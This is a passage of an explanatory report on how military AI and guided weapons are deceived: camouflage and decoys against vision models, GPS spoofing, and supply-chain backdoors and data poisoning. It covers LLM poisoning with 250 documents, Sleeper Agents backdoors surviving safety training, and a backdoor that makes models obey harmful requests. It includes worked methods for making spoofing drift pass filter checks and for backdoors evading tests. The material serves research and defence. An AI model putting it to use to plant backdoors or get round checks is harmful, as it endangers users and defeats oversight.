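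### Tyres, silhouettes and stripes

Evidence from actual wars is much weaker. In the table, "confirmed" means images or a first-hand account support the point, "claimed" means officials or commentators assert it, and "inferred" means outsiders deduce it from the circumstances.

| Deception | Did it happen? | Was a trained model the target? | Did it fool one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marines against DARPA's detector | Confirmed | Confirmed | Confirmed |
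| Tyres on Russian bombers | Confirmed | Inferred | Not shown |
| Bombers painted on Russian tarmac | Confirmed | Inferred | Not shown |
| Striped Russian trucks | Confirmed | Claimed | Inferred |
| Inflatable tanks in Ukraine | Claimed | Not shown | Not shown |
| Iranian decoys in 2026 | Claimed | Not shown | Not shown |

Satellite images from August 2023 show a Tu-95 bomber with tyres on its wings and fuselage at Russia's Engels-2 air base, which Ukrainian drones had repeatedly attacked (The War Zone, *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*). By October 2024, bombers at Olenya, inside the Arctic Circle, had up to 20 tyres on each wing, according to DroneXL (2024). Some observers suggested that the tyres offered physical protection. The War Zone thought it more likely that they were meant to confuse missiles such as the Storm Shadow, which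 compare an infrared picture of the target with stored images. Such matching does not require a trained model, so if The War Zone is right, the tyres may have had little to do with AI.

Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said at a public event in 2024 that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft as a plane when tyres cover its wings. The War Zone took this as confirmation of Russia's purpose, but Business Insider points out that Moore did not specifically mention the Russian aircraft. Her remark supports the narrower claim that tyres can make aircraft harder for vision models to recognise, and she gave no failure rate.

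In June 2025 Ukraine attacked several bomber bases with small drones in Operation Spider's Web. Its security service, the SSU, claimed hits on 41 aircraft at four airfields, including Olenya. The SSU said some of the drones lost their signal and continued under AI control along a planned route (Firstpost, *Ukraine releases new footage of daring AI drone strikes*). Ukraine reportedly trained the software on old Russian aircraft in museums, according to Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025). To judge whether the tyres failed to deceive the drones, an investigator would need to know which of the aircraft carried tyres and whether a pilot or a model steered each drone at the end.

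**Painted silhouettes.** Russia also painted the outlines of Tu-95s on the tarmac at Engels-2 and a false submarine at a naval base, probably to draw imaging missiles away from the real ones. The purpose of the new stripes on its Black Sea warships is less clear. The War Zone suspected an attempt to defeat the Storm Shadow's image matching, but Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, described in its *Russia is painting dark stripes on its warships* how such paint could deceive the person steering a sea drone. The stripes could therefore be meant to fool an older seeker or a human rather than a trained model.

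Russian trucks in Ukraine provide the best wartime evidence of camouflage aimed at AI. In late May 2026, pro-Russian bloggers began showing military trucks painted in black-and-white stripes, as Ukraine stepped up AI-assisted drone attacks on Russian supply vehicles. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* reports that one blogger called the stripes an attempt to confuse drone guidance systems. The War Zone reported that the paint covered even the wheels of some trucks.

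Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, explains in UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that the stripes make a truck unlike the pictures in a classifier's training data. He expects any one design to work only briefly, with engineers retraining the classifier on thousands of striped vehicles and the Russians then changing the paint again. RFE/RL reports that a truck with a swirling pattern has already appeared. An analyst notes in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) that the paint may do little against a thermal camera unless it also reduces the truck's heat signature.

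Humphreys's explanation is consistent with Woo and Lee's finding that even a random roof pattern has much of the effect of an optimised one. The Russians may therefore gain something from stripes without seeing a Ukrainian model. How long they benefit depends on how quickly Ukraine retrains its models. Moore used the tyres to argue that if an army needs six months to adjust its model, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day.

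### Decoys in Ukraine and Iran

Decoys target the step that RAND left out. In the earlier example of 100 launchers among 10,000 vehicles, a detector raised 90 correct alarms and 99 false ones. If the enemy adds 200 inflatable launchers and the detector reports them as readily as real ones, it raises another 180 false alarms. The share of correct alarms falls from 48 per cent to 24, and analysts must check almost twice as many alarms. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that decoys could overwhelm analysts and lead them to ignore the system, though the defender could also use the false alarms as training data.

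Both sides in Ukraine have used physical decoys, the Ukrainians more than the Russians, according to The War Zone. But General David Allvin, then head of the US Air Force, warned in 2024 that an enemy's algorithms would immediately discount a plain inflatable F-35. He wanted decoys that also imitate an aircraft's signature and the daily activity around it.

The strongest evidence from the 2026 war with Iran comes from US intelligence reports described by the New York Times. Militarnyi's *US Intelligence* says Iran's widespread use of decoys and deep caves kept analysts from counting its losses exactly. i24NEWS's *Iran retains significant missile capability despite weeks of US-led strikes* relays the same New York Times report, so it is not independent confirmation. The Spokesman-Review's *Iran has limited the impact of US strikes, intelligence says* reports that Western officials also credited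 Iran's dispersing its launchers and moving them between sites. These accounts describe people struggling to assess damage, but they do not establish that the Maven Smart System mistook a decoy for a launcher.

The evidence for the more dramatic stories is weaker still. On 4 March Israel published infrared video of a strike on an Iranian Mi-17 helicopter, and critics argued that the missile had hit a painting on the ground. Others thought the movement of the smoke showed a real aircraft, according to NDTV's *Did Israel Bomb A Helicopter Painting?*. SeeCheck's *Image of Painted Iranian Aircraft Strike Was Created Using AI* notes that no official has confirmed the decoy theory. Islam's *Image claiming U.S. struck painted fighter jets at an Iranian base* found that a separate image of bombed, painted fighter jets was made with Google's AI tools. The popular video of an inflating Iranian tank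 was also an AI fake, according to The National's *Inflatable tanks and cardboard ayatollahs* (2026).

Some deceptions in the Iran war were meant to fool only people. An Israeli official claimed in NPR's *Old-school tricks and AI tech are weapons in the Iran war* (2026) that, before the first strikes, the United States parked warplanes in southern Israel to distract Iran while Israeli jets prepared at a northern base.

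### Chinese and Russian research

Chinese universities publish capable work on deceiving models, much of it in English. Zhu and colleagues, who tested the foil stickers, work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. A team led from ShanghaiTech University built FAKEBOB, an attack on speaker recognition that only needs to query the model. It succeeded 70 to 100 per cent of the time when played aloud, and 34 to 68 per cent when transferred to other models. Zhang and colleagues took such results as a sign that speech attacks might be approaching military usefulness, although most tests took place in quiet rooms with the loudspeaker beside the microphone. They also cite Chinese attacks on classifiers of military vehicles in radar images, all digital. This research shows that the universities are skilled, but it is not evidence that the Chinese army has adopted any of these methods.

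For Russia, the evidence comes from use at the front. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology initiative, told RFE/RL that Russian forces continuously test new camouflage and Ukraine continuously adapts to it. The change from stripes to swirls suggests that the designs came from trial and error more than from computation, but photographs alone can't rule out that someone tested them against a captured model.

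### Why the public evidence is thin

Armies have good reasons to keep quiet about whether deception works. If Ukraine disclosed whether stripes had defeated its drones, Russia would know whether to paint more trucks or try something else. Brave1 declined to discuss specifics. Jeremy Binnie of the defence intelligence company Janes told The National that the US government has also in effect told satellite companies not to publish images of the Middle East related to the Iran war. This deprives outsiders of a way to check which targets were real. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that as of late November 2026 the Pentagon had still not released its inquiry into the Minab school strike.

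Even an army's own investigators may struggle to find the cause of an error. A detector that misses a hidden truck raises no alarm, so nobody has a reason to look at the picture again. When a missile hits a decoy, the crater looks the same whether a model, an analyst or an older seeker chose the target. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards. He argued that without such checks, a military cannot tell whether its AI tools are making things better or worse.

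Trials could provide some of the missing evidence, but the public ones are small, involving, for example, one Jeep in the desert or eight Marines on a traffic circle. Zhang and colleagues recommended that the Pentagon reproduce published attacks and measure their effect on the models it uses. The Pentagon would probably keep the results secret, since an enemy could use them to learn which tricks work.

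## What do jamming and false navigation signals do to autonomous weapons?

Jamming and false navigation signals can send a weapon off course. The wartime evidence for their effects is better than the evidence for camouflage, because a bomb that lands half a kilometre from its target leaves a crater that anyone with satellite pictures can count.

### How a receiver computes its position

Every satellite in the Global Positioning System (GPS) broadcasts its location and the exact time of transmission. The receiver multiplies the signal's travel time by the speed of light to get a distance. Because the receiver's own clock is slightly wrong, the distance it measures to satellite *i* is

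*ρᵢ* = |*x* − *sᵢ*| + *c* · *b*,

where *x* is the receiver's position, *sᵢ* the satellite's position, *c* the speed of light and *b* the clock error. The position has three coordinates and the clock error is a fourth unknown, so the receiver needs at least four satellites. A timing error of one microsecond changes a distance by 300 metres.

Satellite navigation signals are easy to drown out because they come from about 20,000 kilometres away, and the power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. A jammer 20 kilometres from the receiver is a thousand times closer than the satellite, so if both transmit evenly in all directions, each watt from the jammer arrives a million times stronger. Phone-sized GPS jammers sell for about $30, according to Focus's *РЭБ против КАБ и "Шахедов"*.

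A spoofer transmits imitations of the satellite signals, with delays its operator chooses. If all the delays are equal, the receiver wrongly corrects its clock and computes the right position but the wrong time. To move the computed position 300 metres east, the spoofer must make the signal from a satellite low in the west arrive a microsecond late and the signal from one low in the east arrive a microsecond early.

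If false navigation signals appear abruptly, the receiver may lose the real ones and raise an alarm. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes a smoother method, in which the false signals began within a few metres of the real ones, became slightly stronger, and then moved slowly away, and the receiver followed them.

### How slow drift passes the navigation filter

Most drones and guided munitions also carry an inertial unit, which measures acceleration and rotation. It needs no outside signal, but its errors grow quickly. An accelerometer error of 0.01 m/s², a thousandth of gravity, puts the estimated position off by 18 metres after one minute and 72 metres after two. A program called a Kalman filter therefore combines inertial and satellite data. It predicts the position from the inertial unit, compares the prediction with the satellite reading, and moves its estimate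 part of the way towards that reading.

The filter can also reject readings that disagree too much with its prediction. If the disagreement is *d* and its normal standard error is *σ*, the filter computes

*q* = (*d* / *σ*)².

If there is no attack and the errors are normally distributed, *q* exceeds 3.84 only 5 per cent of the time. *Towards Resilient UAV* (2019) calls this chi-square test a widely used way to detect attacks.

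Suppose *σ* is 10 metres. If a spoofer shifts the satellite position by 30 metres, *q* is 9 and the filter rejects the reading. If the shift is 5 metres, *q* is 0.25 and the filter accepts it. The filter then moves its estimate towards the false position, so another 5-metre shift also looks small. If the filter fully adopted each reading, *q* would stay at 0.25, and at one update a second its estimate would be 300 metres off after a minute.

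Real filters correct for only a fraction *K* of each disagreement, so the gap between prediction and reading grows towards 5/*K* metres. If *K* is 0.5, the gap levels off at 10 metres and *q* at 1, so the attack still passes. If *K* is 0.2, the gap grows towards 25 metres, and *q* exceeds 3.84 at the seventh update. These figures ignore random noise. A better inertial unit lets engineers choose a lower *K*, because its predictions are more reliable. But the attacker can shift the false position more slowly. At 3 metres per update, with *K* still at 0.2, *q* levels off at 2.25, which is below 3.84.

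Engineers can't simply tighten the threshold, because even the 5 per cent test raises a false alarm about every 20 seconds in normal flight. According to *SSD* (2025), they usually fix the filter's noise settings before take-off, although a change in the drone's motion can make the filter rely more on satellite data. *Infrastructure-enabled GPS Spoofing Detection and Correction* (2022) cites a gradual-drift attack that reportedly succeeded over 90 per cent of the time against production-grade self-driving software.

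### Independent checks

One remedy is to look for small disagreements that persist in the same direction. The average of 16 independent readings has a standard error of 2.5 metres, so a constant 5-metre disagreement gives a *q* of 4 and fails the test, but by then the false position is 80 metres out. An earlier method described in *Carrier-phase and IMU based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Ground Vehicles* (2022) took 15 seconds to detect a drift of 5 metres per second, by which time the position had drifted 75 metres.

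A drone can use a camera to find its position without radio. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes drones that spot landmarks as they fly. This method needs visible landmarks and an up-to-date map, so it can fail in fog, in snow or over open water.

Signal authentication adds a cryptographic signature that a spoofer cannot forge. Military GPS signals are encrypted, which makes them very hard to imitate. According to Shepard and colleagues, the civilian schemes proposed as of 2012 would have authenticated each satellite's signal only once every five minutes, so a short drone flight could end before a check. Authentication does not help when jamming prevents a receiver from picking up the satellites' signals.

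Antenna arrays help against jamming by combining the signals from several antenna elements so that those from a chosen direction cancel out. Each cancelled direction requires an extra element, so a four-element array can suppress three jammers. Russia's Kometa array began with four elements, and Ukraine overcame it by deploying more jammers, Focus reports. Russia then went to 8 elements, then 12, then 16. Ukrainian specialists have since found 32-element versions on attack drones, according to TechRadar's *Russia finds a devastatingly simple way*. Arrays can also help expose a spoofer, because signals from one transmitter all arrive from the same direction, while those from real satellites arrive from across the sky.

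### Two drones and a disputed capture

Shepard and colleagues tested their spoofer in June 2012 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, at the invitation of the Department of Homeland Security. The target was an unmodified Hornet Mini, a helicopter drone about five feet long owned by the University of Texas. It hovered at about 60 feet while the spoofer transmitted from a hilltop 620 metres away. When the false signals indicated that the drone was rising, its autopilot flew it down towards the ground.

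The drone took its height from an altimeter and ignored the GPS height. But its filter still used the GPS vertical velocity to predict the next height, so false GPS signals could distort its height estimate. An independent sensor therefore gives little protection if false data can enter the calculation by another route.

UT Austin's *Todd Humphreys' Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* calls the team's test the first unequivocal demonstration that a spoofer can commandeer a drone. The spoofer controlled the drone only briefly, and a safety pilot stood by. Shepard and colleagues found it easy to make a drone crash but hard to steer it precisely, because the attacker needs to know its true position to within metres at every moment. They attacked only civilian signals.

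Iran's claim to have done the same to a much more advanced aircraft is unproven. In December 2011, Iran displayed a nearly intact American RQ-170 stealth drone. An anonymous Iranian engineer claimed that Iran had jammed the drone's communications, which switched it to autopilot, and then fed it false coordinates so that it landed in Iran. US experts quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?* said this would require overcoming at least three major technical hurdles. Silicon UK's *Iranians Claim Hack Brought Down US Drone Spy Plane* reports that a senior US official called the claim "ludicrous" to Fox News and that the US military blamed a malfunction. Shepard and colleagues also considered the claim highly questionable, since the drone should have been using encrypted signals. They mention a conjecture that the drone fell back on civilian GPS when Iran jammed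 the military signal, which would make the claim more plausible. The drone's nearly intact condition is consistent with spoofing but doesn't prove it.

More recently, the company Fly Group Ukraine told TechRadar that its devices send false coordinates to Russian attack drones and gradually turn them away from cities. This would be a combat use of the slow drift in the filter example, but the company's statement is the only evidence for it.

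### GPS-guided munitions in Ukraine

The Excalibur artillery shell steers by inertial navigation and corrects itself with GPS. A confidential Ukrainian assessment, obtained by the Washington Post and described in the Sun Journal, put the shell's hit rate at over 50 per cent in early 2023 and below 10 per cent several months later. The assessment attributed the drop to Russian jamming, but noted that crews fired far fewer shells in the later period and that nobody observed where many of them landed.

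In *Too Critical to Fail*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, Patt (2024) reported a sharper fall in accuracy, from 70 to 6 per cent after six weeks, crediting Jack Watling of RUSI. Yet Defense One (2024) quotes Patt as saying that the same fall took "a matter of a few months". The sources agree that accuracy collapsed within months, but the starting rate and the speed of the fall are uncertain.

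American JDAM kits, which turn ordinary bombs into guided ones, were introduced in February 2023, and within weeks the bombs were missing by 20 metres to 1.2 kilometres. The manufacturer delivered a version more resistant to jamming that May, but Russia increased its jamming. Hit rates reached a low in July, though they were above 60 per cent for much of the year. Nearly 90 per cent of air-dropped GBU-39 bombs hit, but Ukrainian officials called a ground-launched version of the same bomb ineffective, so a weapon's record with one launch method may be a poor guide to its performance with another.

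Russian glide bombs later became more accurate despite Ukrainian electronic warfare. Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) reports that the Ukrainian outlet Texty counted craters in satellite pictures to judge how well the bombs were hitting the tree lines where troops shelter. In June 2025, 285 of 704 craters in one area lay outside open fields, 1.3 times the 218 expected by chance. In another area between May and July 2026, the ratio was between about 2 and 3.5. Texty attributes the improvement to better antenna arrays. But it didn't know the intended targets, and the two areas were on different parts of the front, so the ratios show a trend more than an accuracy rate.

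### Onboard AI as the answer to jamming

None of these munitions needed a trained model, but small attack drones increasingly carry one, mainly because jamming also cuts the link to the pilot. In 2024, according to The Christian Science Monitor, a Ukrainian official estimated that most first-person-view drone units hit their targets 30 to 50 per cent of the time, and new pilots as little as 10 per cent. The official said jamming was the main problem and predicted a hit rate of about 80 per cent with AI.

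Like the Kolibri's pilot, operators of AI-guided drones typically mark the target from 500 to 1,000 metres away, about the range of Russian tactical jammers, a Ukrainian deputy minister told Janes. Both armies have turned to cameras or radar for guidance, and some drones instead trail a fibre-optic cable that keeps the pilot in control, the Hudson Institute notes. Most published performance figures are Ukrainian.

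AI guidance has spread quickly among Ukraine's drones. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates its large-scale use to 2025 on short-range drones and to 2026 on fixed-wing drones that attack supply convoys. In *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence claims that successful AI-guided strikes have risen tenfold since the start of 2026, but it doesn't give the number of attempts, so units may simply have launched ten times as many drones.

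Better evidence would include a hit rate and the conditions under which it was achieved. Breaking Defense (2025) reports a CSIS finding that AI raised the odds of a hit "three- or four-fold". RBC-Ukraine relays a report that the first ten launches with The Fourth Law's TFL-1 guidance module all hit. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* cites a Russian Telegram channel that put the success rate of the Hornet, a fixed-wing Ukrainian drone, above 80 per cent.

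| Evidence | Reported result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS, 2025 | Three to four times the odds of a hit | Combat |
| TFL-1 module, 2025 | 10 hits in 10 launches | Early tests |
| Russian channel on the Hornet, 2026 | Above 80% | Combat, an outside estimate |
| Ministry of Defence trial, 2026 | 6 of 7 makers passed | Test range, moving vehicle |

A drone that hits its target in ten out of ten launches could still have a true hit rate as low as about 74 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. In the ministry's trial, which is the best documented, each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. A maker needed at least two hits in three attempts to pass. A drone that hits with probability *p* passes with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, so one that hits only half the time has an even chance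 of passing. The published scenario includes no jamming, decoys or camouflage. A Ministry of Defence trial of other first-person-view drones in May 2026 did include jamming, but the ministry gave no hit rates.

Users also disagree about how well the guidance works. One pilot told Reuters (*Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, 2025) that he could not have hit an apparent tank 20 kilometres away without it. Another, whose unit had tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "raw, unfinished tech" that struggled with vehicles on uneven ground. Makers and front-line units use many different modules, so both pilots may be right. The evidence makes it likely that onboard guidance works better than an ordinary radio link under heavy jamming, but not that it works 80 per cent of the time against an enemy trying to deceive it.

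### The risk moves to the camera

Once the drone no longer needs its link, the enemy has less reason to jam it and more reason to interfere with what its camera sees, using the methods described in the previous two sections. Unlike a painted truck, a jammer has to transmit a signal, which an opponent can use to locate and destroy it. Ukrainian forces used drones to do this before some of their rocket strikes. A jammer also protects only the area around it, while a pattern that defeats a common guidance module could work against every drone with that module until engineers retrain the model. Ukraine built some of its models by retraining publicly available ones, according to Breaking Defense, which gives Russia the head start that open-weight models offer an attacker.

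A jammed drone usually crashes or misses, and its crew knows that something went wrong, but a drone that locks on to the wrong vehicle destroys it. At 90 km/h, a drone covers the last 500 metres in 20 seconds. If jamming has cut the link, the pilot can't call off the strike when a civilian car pulls in front of the target.

If a drone uses the same camera to navigate by landmarks and to find its target, smoke or snow could send it to the wrong place and then make it misjudge what is there. Longer flights increase this danger. An expert interviewed by UNN gave the example of a drone that flies 200 kilometres on its own, makes an error on the way and ends up threatening friendly troops or civilians.

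## How can a model be corrupted before it reaches the field?

Anyone who can change a model's training data or parameter file can give it a hidden behaviour, called a backdoor, before it is deployed. The model can still pass every ordinary test. Researchers have built many such backdoors, but Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) write in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme, that hidden triggers have not yet appeared outside the laboratory.

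### The supply chain

Suppose a contractor is building a detector to find missile launchers in drone video. It will probably start from a base model that another company trained on public pictures. The contractor then fine-tunes this model, training it further on a smaller, specialised set of examples, and compresses it to fit the drone's computer. It also sends out updates as the enemy changes its equipment.

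| Stage | Who could tamper | How |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting or buying data | Website owners, data sellers, the enemy being photographed | Plant or replace pictures |
| Labelling | Staff of an outside labelling company | Mislabel chosen pictures |
| Base model | Its developer, or an intruder in a model repository | Build in a backdoor that later versions inherit |
| Fine-tuning | The contractor's engineers, or an intruder in a rented data centre | Add poisoned examples or edit parameters |
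| Compression | Whoever supplies or runs the software | Change the model after testing |
| Updates | Anyone who can approve or send one | Replace a tested model |

Tampering with public data is cheap. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses, so anyone who buys an expired address can replace the picture there. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and American, Australian, British and New Zealand partners, estimates that an effective attack usually costs about $1,000, and $60 for one dataset. It also warns that Wikipedia publishes copies of its text at known times twice a month, so an attacker who edits pages just before the copying starts could poison as much as 6.5 per cent of the text.

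A military archive of drone video is harder for an enemy to tamper with, but the enemy still controls how its own equipment looks in the video. It could paint the same stripe on all its launchers in peacetime and remove it when war begins. A model that had learned to look for the stripe would then miss launchers, even though every label in its training data was correct.

A corrupted base model can affect many systems at once. According to Reese and colleagues, the first work on backdoors in image classifiers, *BadNets*, found that a backdoor could survive when someone adapted the model to a new task. In another early attack, the attacker needed no training data and instead constructed artificial examples from the model itself. Researchers have also uploaded a tampered language model under a name resembling a trusted supplier's. The security company Wiz gained unauthorised access to public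 and private models on Hugging Face, the largest public model repository.

Insiders need no such break-in. A ByteDance intern allegedly sabotaged the company's model training by altering code.

Compression stores each parameter with fewer digits, so the drone carries a slightly different model from the one the engineers trained. Hong and colleagues showed in *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) that an attacker can exploit this difference to plant a backdoor that becomes active only after compression. A test of the uncompressed model would therefore miss it.

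### How a backdoor gets past a test

To build a backdoor, the attacker takes some training pictures of launchers, adds a small orange square to each roof and changes the label to "truck". The contractor mixes these pictures with the clean ones and trains as usual. The training program then looks for parameters *θ* that minimise

sum over clean pictures of *L*(*f*_θ(*x*), *y*) + sum over poisoned pictures of *L*(*f*_θ(*x* with trigger), *y*ₜ),

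where *y*ₜ is the attacker's chosen label. A large network has enough parameters to make both sums small. It learns to recognise launchers, and also to call anything with an orange square a truck. In the field, the enemy paints orange squares on its launchers.

An ordinary test estimates only the error on clean pictures. If no test picture contains the trigger, a backdoored model can score as well as one without a backdoor, however many pictures the testers use. If the orange square appears by chance in one picture in a million, a test on 10,000 pictures has a 1 per cent chance of including it, and even then the testers would probably record the error as an ordinary mistake. Independent test data (see the section on testing) prevents a supplier from choosing easy pictures but is no more likely to contain the trigger.

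Testers cannot try every trigger either. A grid of 5 by 5 black or white squares allows about 34 million patterns, and varying the size, colour or position adds more. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can give some kinds of model a backdoor that no practical amount of querying will reveal.

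The attacker has to keep the damage narrow enough to go unnoticed in testing. *AutoDetect* (2025), a study of poisoned detectors in military use, notes that extensive testing would expose a model that failed on a whole class of objects without any trigger. The study therefore focuses on attacks that use a visible patch.

An inspector looking through the training pictures might notice launchers labelled as trucks. Some attacks avoid this by slightly altering correctly labelled pictures. Others leave the pictures unaltered and mislabel only those with some natural feature, such as a red car, which then becomes the trigger.

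### Experiments on pictures

How often a backdoor works depends heavily on its trigger. Reese and colleagues describe a 2024 competition whose organisers planted 16 backdoors in one image classifier. Four small patches, such as a smiley face or a green star, changed the classifier's answer in 92 to 98 per cent of pictures. Eight everyday objects, including a fork, a chair and a potted plant, did so in only 18 to 43 per cent. An everyday object attracts less suspicion, but an enemy that wants to hide a launcher from continuous video needs a trigger that works in nearly every frame. A less reliable trigger could still create an occasional false target.

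A detector gives the attacker more options than a classifier, because it reports where an object is as well as what it is. *DETOUR* (2026) describes an earlier attack, AnywhereDoor, in which one trigger placed anywhere in the picture could make the detector miss objects or misclassify them. *OOBA* (2026) presents an attack designed for aerial imagery, in which the trigger makes the detector put an object in the wrong place. On a targeting map, that error could lead to a strike on the wrong building even when the object was identified correctly.

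The closest public experiment to a military system is *Adversarial attacks on object detection systems* (Buhrii, 2023), a Ukrainian university study. Buhrii trained a YOLO detector, from the same family as those in the patch experiments, to find armoured vehicles in satellite images, then compromised it with a known backdoor method and compared attacks of different strengths. The study shows that the method also works when the targets are military, but not that anyone could get poisoned pictures into an army's own data.

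The trigger also has to work outdoors. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) criticises earlier work for ignoring how physical conditions change a trigger's appearance. RAND's objection to adversarial patches applies here too, since a drone must be close enough to resolve the orange square. But someone planting a backdoor can choose a large, simple trigger in advance, whereas the maker of an adversarial patch has to use whatever pattern the calculation produces.

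### The 250-document study

Developers train language models on far more text than anyone could read. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1 per cent, to corrupt a model. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (word fragments), the attacker would need about 155,000 documents of the size used in the experiment below.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI company Anthropic, found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to corrupt a model. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The poisoned documents were meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger and normal text otherwise. Each contained up to 1,000 characters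 of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The trigger was the word "sudo", according to ExecutiveGov, a US government-contracting news site.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, a number that rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 meant the text was visibly damaged, and the trigger caused rises of more than 200.

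ExecutiveGov writes that 250 documents can compromise a model "of any size", but the experiment stopped at 13 billion parameters, and many current models are much larger. The effect was also fairly harmless, because the model produced gibberish, which a user would notice at once. A military attacker might want a model that leaves one brigade out of its summaries whenever a report mentions a certain village. Souly and colleagues do not know whether such complex behaviour would take more poisoned documents.

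The researchers did get similar results with two other behaviours. One backdoor made a model switch from English to German. The other, planted during fine-tuning, made a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. In that case too, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

The biggest gap is that Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive later training. Developers turn a raw language model into an assistant by training it further on good answers and human preferences. Other evidence is mixed. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, which Reese and colleagues summarise, found that a backdoor that made models produce gibberish survived this step when poison made up 0.001 per cent of the training data, but its models had at most 7 billion parameters.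 In *Sleeper Agents*, backdoors survived safety training, and training against attacks sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger better. But the researchers had planted those backdoors deliberately, not through web pages. Nobody has yet shown that a few hundred poisoned web pages can put a harmful backdoor in a finished assistant.

### The Pravda network

Propagandists can try to influence language models without a trigger by publishing a lot of text. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts. According to ExecutiveGov, a study in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists described a coordinated attempt by the network to make AI models repeat Russian propaganda. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab later found that popular chatbots cited websites linked to the network.

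These citations show that the material reaches users, but not that it has changed any model's parameters, because a chatbot may cite a page it has just found in a web search. The operator can then block the site, whereas removing material absorbed in training may require retraining the model. The same distinction separates poisoning from prompt injection, which the next section covers.

Both are relevant to the Pentagon because its GenAI.mil platform gives staff access to commercial language models. But the findings are about public chatbots, and the versions on GenAI.mil may search different sources.

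### Model theft

An enemy that steals a model gains white-box access, meaning it can inspect the model's internals. In RAND's test on small images, attackers without the model did nearly as much damage as those with it, so the main benefit of theft may be that the enemy can check before a battle whether its camouflage works.

An adversary can get a model from an insider as well as from a captured drone. Reese and colleagues list several insider cases, including one in which US prosecutors charged a Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets to start a company in China. The known cases mostly concern commercial gain, but an employee who can copy a model file for a competitor could also copy it for an intelligence service.

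An attacker can also copy a model's behaviour without obtaining the file. It sends the model many inputs *x*, records the answers *f*(*x*) and trains a substitute *g* to minimise

average over *x* of *D*(*f*(*x*), *g*(*x*)),

where *D* measures how much two answers differ. Small Wars Journal's *When AI Turns Against the Machine* (2026), an opinion article by a US Army Reserve officer, claims that surprisingly few queries are enough for many kinds of model, but gives no figures. The method suits a commercial base model that anyone can query, but not closed command software.

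### Records and signatures

The 2025 guidance mainly recommends keeping track of where data came from and who changed it. The basic tool is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, which changes if anyone alters it. If the publisher of a picture collection lists a hash for each picture, a developer can discard any picture that no longer matches its hash. This should defeat the trick with expired web addresses, provided the picture was clean when the publisher computed the hash.

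A digital signature adds proof of who approved a file, but an engineer with signing rights can still sign poisoned data. In their guidance, the agencies also ask suppliers of base models to certify that their training data contained no known compromised material, which doesn't cover poison the suppliers failed to notice. Pages collected from the web often have no trusted original to compare them with. The agencies accept that filtering such data is a "best-effort endeavor" and advise organisations not to use it if they cannot check it.

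Two other parts of the guidance are less convincing. It suggests adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned data, but this made little difference in experiments that Souly and colleagues published five months later. It also treats a sudden change in performance as a sign of attack and a gradual one as a sign of ordinary drift, but a backdoored model shows neither until the enemy displays the trigger.

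### Looking for the backdoor

A buyer that cannot inspect the training data can still examine the finished model. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, launched its TrojAI programme in 2019 to develop ways of doing this. Research teams submitted detection programs, and the testers ran them on hidden sets of clean and backdoored models.

The teams settled on two main methods. One is weight analysis, in which an examiner looks for statistical oddities in the model's parameters without running it. This is fast and works best on small models when the examiner has similar models for comparison, but in a large model the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect.

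**Trigger inversion** tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each label *c*, the program looks for a pattern *t* and a mask *m*, which marks the pixels to replace, that minimise

average over clean pictures of *L*(*f*(*x* with *t* pasted at *m*), *c*) + *λ* · size of *m*.

The weight *λ* sets how heavily the program penalizes large patches. Size matters because almost any model will label a launcher as a truck if a picture of a truck covers the launcher. If a tiny patch makes the model label nearly every picture as a truck, the model probably has a backdoor.

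The programme scored each detector by the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a clean one. Guessing gives a score of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1. The table gives the best listed scores for trigger inversion in five of the rounds.

| Models examined | Round | Best score |
|---|---|---|
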